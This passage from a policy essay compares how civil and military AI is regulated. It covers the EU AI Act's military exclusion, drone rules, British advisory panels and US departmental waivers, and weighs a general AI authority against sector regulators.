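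Small drones are often exempt from full aviation certification as well. In a recital to its rules on drone products, the European Union states that some low-risk drones should not go through standard aeronautical procedures. They follow a product-safety route more like the one for toys or tools. The method EASA is developing for neural networks in cockpits may therefore never apply to the network in this drone. Unless the Commission adds AI requirements to the drone product rules, neither system covers the obstacle network, even though its failure could injure someone.

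The network that marks people has no safety function and probably isn't high-risk when used to inspect power lines. If the police add software that matches faces, it becomes a biometric system, which the Act regulates whether or not it is part of a product. The Act classes most such systems as high-risk and largely bans the police from identifying faces in public in real time. Section B does not change this, because it covers only AI that is high-risk as part of a product. The Act does not apply when the army matches faces.

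What happens to the drone after its design matters just as much, as the preamble explains:

| What happens | Does the AI Act apply? | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells one model to civil and military buyers | Yes | The company |
| An army buys a civil model and uses it, modified or not | Not to the army's use | Nobody |
| The company builds a model only for armies | No | Nobody |
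| An army lends its military drone to an aid organisation after a flood | Yes, while the aid organisation uses it | The aid organisation, unless the drone already complies |

In the last case, the preamble places the duty on the aid organisation, the party that knows least about the system. The organisation did not choose the training data and probably can't obtain it, and the company may have no duty to help because it sold the drone only for military use. A careful organisation would refuse the drone, but one that was desperate would fly it anyway.

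The rules also affect what the company sells. If documents and tests for a face-matching version cost €400,000 and the company expects 1,000 civil sales, compliance adds €400 to each drone. With only 50 civil sales it adds €8,000, and the company might give up the civil market and sell only to armies. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) treats this kind of effect on the market as a risk to defence, and calls the boundaries of military exclusions "porous" because so much of the technology has both civil and military uses. The rules can also help an army that buys a model also sold to police forces, because it can ask for the documentation the company already has to keep.

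The military exclusion is also narrower than it looks, because it covers AI systems and the Act deals with general-purpose models separately. On a plain reading, a company that sells a large model in Europe must still document it for the AI Office even if armies build targeting tools on it, but the office would not learn about the tools.

Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, who calls the line between civil and military AI "increasingly blurred" and notes that some European companies sell to both armies and police. An aviation authority may look at how this drone flies, a national AI authority may look at the police's face matching, and the defence ministry may look at the army's use, but none of them sees everything. If the army discovers that the network misses people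 at dusk, the Act does not oblige it to tell the electricity company.

### Britain's regulators and panels

Britain relies on its existing regulators, from medicines to broadcasting, to apply the government's five AI principles with the powers they already have. This works well where a regulator has strong powers, as in aviation, but does little for software that no regulator covers. In defence, the same ministry buys and supervises military targeting software.

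Some civil advisory bodies have closed. The government's page *AI Council* describes a non-statutory committee of independent experts whose members were confirmed by ministers. Its main job was to support the growth of AI and promote its use, though it also looked at ethical data sharing. The council last met on 21 June 2023, and the government then planned to consult its members individually. Because the council was non-statutory, ministers could end it without a vote in Parliament.

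The Responsible AI Advisory Panel is the nearest civil equivalent to the defence panel. Under terms published in July 2025, it advises the Government Digital Service and reports to a minister. Its members are unpaid and serve for one year, which the government may extend. They spend one or two hours a month on the panel, compared with about two hours a quarter for members of the defence panel. The panel took seven and a half months to hold its first meeting, in March 2026, and the government will review after a year whether it should continue.

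Its advantages include an independent chair and the ability to propose its own work programme, although it must discuss this with the minister. It can also examine individual government projects in detail, and must write the minister a report at the end of the year. Its 14 other members include people from the Trades Union Congress, local government and Lloyds Banking Group. One of them, Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton, was also on the defence panel's 2024 membership list, which suggests that the pool of experts is small.

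The panel's remit formally covers AI across government, including the defence ministry, but it can see only projects classified up to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a level below SECRET. It could therefore examine the ministry's payroll software but usually not a program that ranks targets. Project teams have to come before the panel only if the minister asks, and ministers may ignore the panel's advice.

### American policies and waivers

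US federal agencies regulate AI in their own fields, as the FAA does for aircraft. The main rules for the government's own use of AI are in a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It calls for agencies to take special care with "high-impact" uses, which serve as a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Like the 2024 rules it replaced, it does not cover national security systems.

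Each department then writes its own policy. The Department of Homeland Security includes airport security and the Coast Guard, which is one of the armed forces. MeriTalk reports that the department revised its AI directive in 2026, which also covers its intelligence work and national security systems. The department still forbids staff to rely on AI output alone for arrests, searches or refusals of benefits. The chief AI officer can approve uses and order staff to retire any that break the rules.

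The same officer can now waive any requirement of the directive, including its bans. A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, and the officer must consult the relevant officials and record the reasons. The directive now requires human oversight only for high-impact uses. In January 2025 the duty covered AI that affected safety or rights and AI used for significant decisions.

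Waivers can be reasonable, because a rule without exceptions gives people a reason to redefine their projects to avoid it, as a military service may do when it classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous. But the person who grants waivers should not also be responsible for spreading AI through the department. The Pentagon must tell Congress about its waivers for autonomous weapons, but MeriTalk does not mention a similar duty at Homeland Security.

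The White House uses a separate instrument for military AI, the June 2026 memorandum in which the president told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A president can issue such an order without Congress, and it covers systems that the budget office's rules leave out. But only the president can enforce it, since no court or committee can penalise the Pentagon for missing a deadline in it, and a later president can cancel it unilaterally.

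On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It covers how companies control their own systems. It might therefore improve a model that the Pentagon buys, but the company's auditor would not see which targets the Pentagon's software proposes. A company that broke its promise would risk bad publicity, as Axon did when it ignored its ethics board.

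### The bodies side by side

The table compares formal powers.

| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints its head or members | What it can see | Can it stop a system? | What it publishes | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British defence AI ethics panel | Terms of reference | The ministry | Papers that officials choose | No | Minutes, some with redactions | None |
| French defence ethics committee | Ministerial order | The minister | Classified papers, but nobody must supply them | No | Opinions, if the minister agrees | None |
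| US reviewers of autonomous weapons | Departmental directive | The president, with the Senate's consent | Designs, plans and test results | Yes, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver | Nothing, though Congress gets reports | Refusal |
| Pentagon's Responsible AI Division | Departmental memos | The department | What project teams share | No | Guidance | None |
| UK Military Aviation Authority | Charter from the defence secretary | The ministry | Safety evidence, audits | Yes | Its rules | Loss of certificate or approval |
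| EASA | EU law | A board of member states and the Commission | Safety evidence, audits | Yes | Rules and certificates | Loss of certificate |
| Civil accident investigators | Treaty and national law | Each state | Wreckage, recorders, witnesses | No | Final reports | None, but regulators must reply to foreign recommendations |
| National AI Act authorities | EU and national law | Each state | Documents, data and sometimes source code | Yes | Varies by state | Fines, withdrawal from sale |
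| EU AI Office | EU law | The Commission | Documents, premises, systems | Yes | Decisions, with names | Fines, daily penalties |
| British Responsible AI Advisory Panel | Terms of reference | The government | Projects up to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | No | Short summaries | None |
| US Homeland Security chief AI officer | Departmental directive | The department | The department's own AI | Yes, but can also waive the rules | A yearly list of civil uses | Order to end a use |

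Six of the eleven bodies can stop a system. Three of them, EASA and the two kinds of AI Act authority, get their powers from EU law. The other three get theirs from an order that the head of the department can rewrite. A defence secretary who dislikes a refusal can therefore change the rules that allowed it, but the head of an airline cannot change EASA's rules.

The civil regulators in the table that can stop a system also publish their rules, and most publish at least some of their decisions. In defence, different bodies do these things. The American reviewers can refuse a weapon but publish nothing, while the ethics committees publish their views but have no power to refuse a system. Britain's Military Aviation Authority comes closest to doing both, though only for flight safety.

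The British civil panel has no more power than the defence panel, although it deals with much less sensitive systems, so secrecy does not fully explain why the panels are weak. The civil panel is weak because the government chose to make it advisory. Accident investigators can't stop anything either, but they have influence because they see the evidence, publish their findings and get replies to some of their recommendations.

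None of the bodies in the table can readily punish a ministry. Fines and the refusal of certificates mostly work against companies, which lose money if they cannot sell. An armed force does not lose a licence for fielding a bad program, and a fine would only move public money from one account to another. A ministry has to be held accountable through individuals, such as a minister who must answer to parliament or a commander who may face prosecution.

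The AI Act's authorities look stronger in the table than they are today. EASA has refused and withdrawn certificates for years, whereas most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply and some national authorities barely exist. Even long-established agencies often use their powers differently from what the law suggests, so nobody can know yet whether a national authority would take a popular product off the market.

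### One general authority or many sector bodies?

Aviation provides the best case for leaving AI to sector bodies. The worst recent failure of automation in an airliner, on the Boeing 737 MAX, did not involve machine learning. An AI authority would probably have had no reason to examine the system, but an expert in flight controls would have been well placed to question its reliance on one sensor. Most dangers from AI in a cockpit will be similar, because they arise when software interacts with a tired pilot, a dirty sensor or bad weather.

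Sector regulators also have their powers already. EASA can refuse an aircraft before its first flight, while much of the AI Act's enforcement begins after a product is on sale. If a second authority had to approve the aircraft, it would either repeat EASA's tests or rely on them, and repeating them would delay safety improvements too. The EU's legislators moved machinery to Section B because they feared such overlaps.

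Secrecy is the third argument for sector bodies, and it is no stronger against a general authority than it was against outside watchdogs. A general authority could train a few inspectors for military work and get them security clearance.

One argument for a general authority is consistency. The obstacle network in the imaginary drone might also go into a delivery robot and a car, and the aviation, machinery and vehicle regulators would each decide how much test data is enough. The method for showing that the data represent real conditions should be much the same for all three, though different limits can be right, since a car carries passengers and a small drone does not. Three regulators working out that method separately will waste scarce engineers' time. Constantino and van der Linden, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, question the Act's claim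 to regulate AI uniformly across all sectors, and they discuss transport as well as the military.

Another argument for general AI governance is that a body supervising a hundred industries depends less on any one of them than the FAA did on Boeing. But a general authority would also have even fewer people who understand aircraft than the FAA had, so it would rely more on what the manufacturer told it. A general body can also have conflicting aims. The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, which also wants European companies to develop and adopt more AI, so it faces a milder version of the Pentagon AI office's problem of both promoting and supervising AI.

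Supporters of a general authority could also argue that it would follow a dual-use system from buyer to buyer, but the drone example only partly supports this. The EU already has a general law, which no longer covers the drone once the army starts using it because legislators excluded military use. A single authority under the same law would not close that gap, but it could close the one around small civil drones.

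The EU's compromise for civil aviation seems about right. A general law sets out what any high-risk system should achieve, and the sector regulator works out how to achieve it. It would be better if the Commission had to explain publicly how each aviation rule meets the general requirements, or why it does not.

The choice is different in defence, because the argument for sector bodies assumes that a strong one exists. Britain has one for military flying, but none of the countries considered here has one for targeting software, where the only approvals are those that ministries give themselves. Keeping general AI authorities out of defence would therefore mostly leave ministries to supervise themselves, and expertise alone doesn't justify that.

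A general authority with full powers over weapons is politically unlikely, and it would know little about combat. But a legislature could extend the aviation duty to defence, requiring the ministry to take the general requirements into account and explain any departures to a parliamentary committee. The French ethics committee's worry about slow procedures would be easier to address, since no outside body would approve individual systems. If the army switched off the logs that the police version of the drone has to keep, the ministry would have to explain why.
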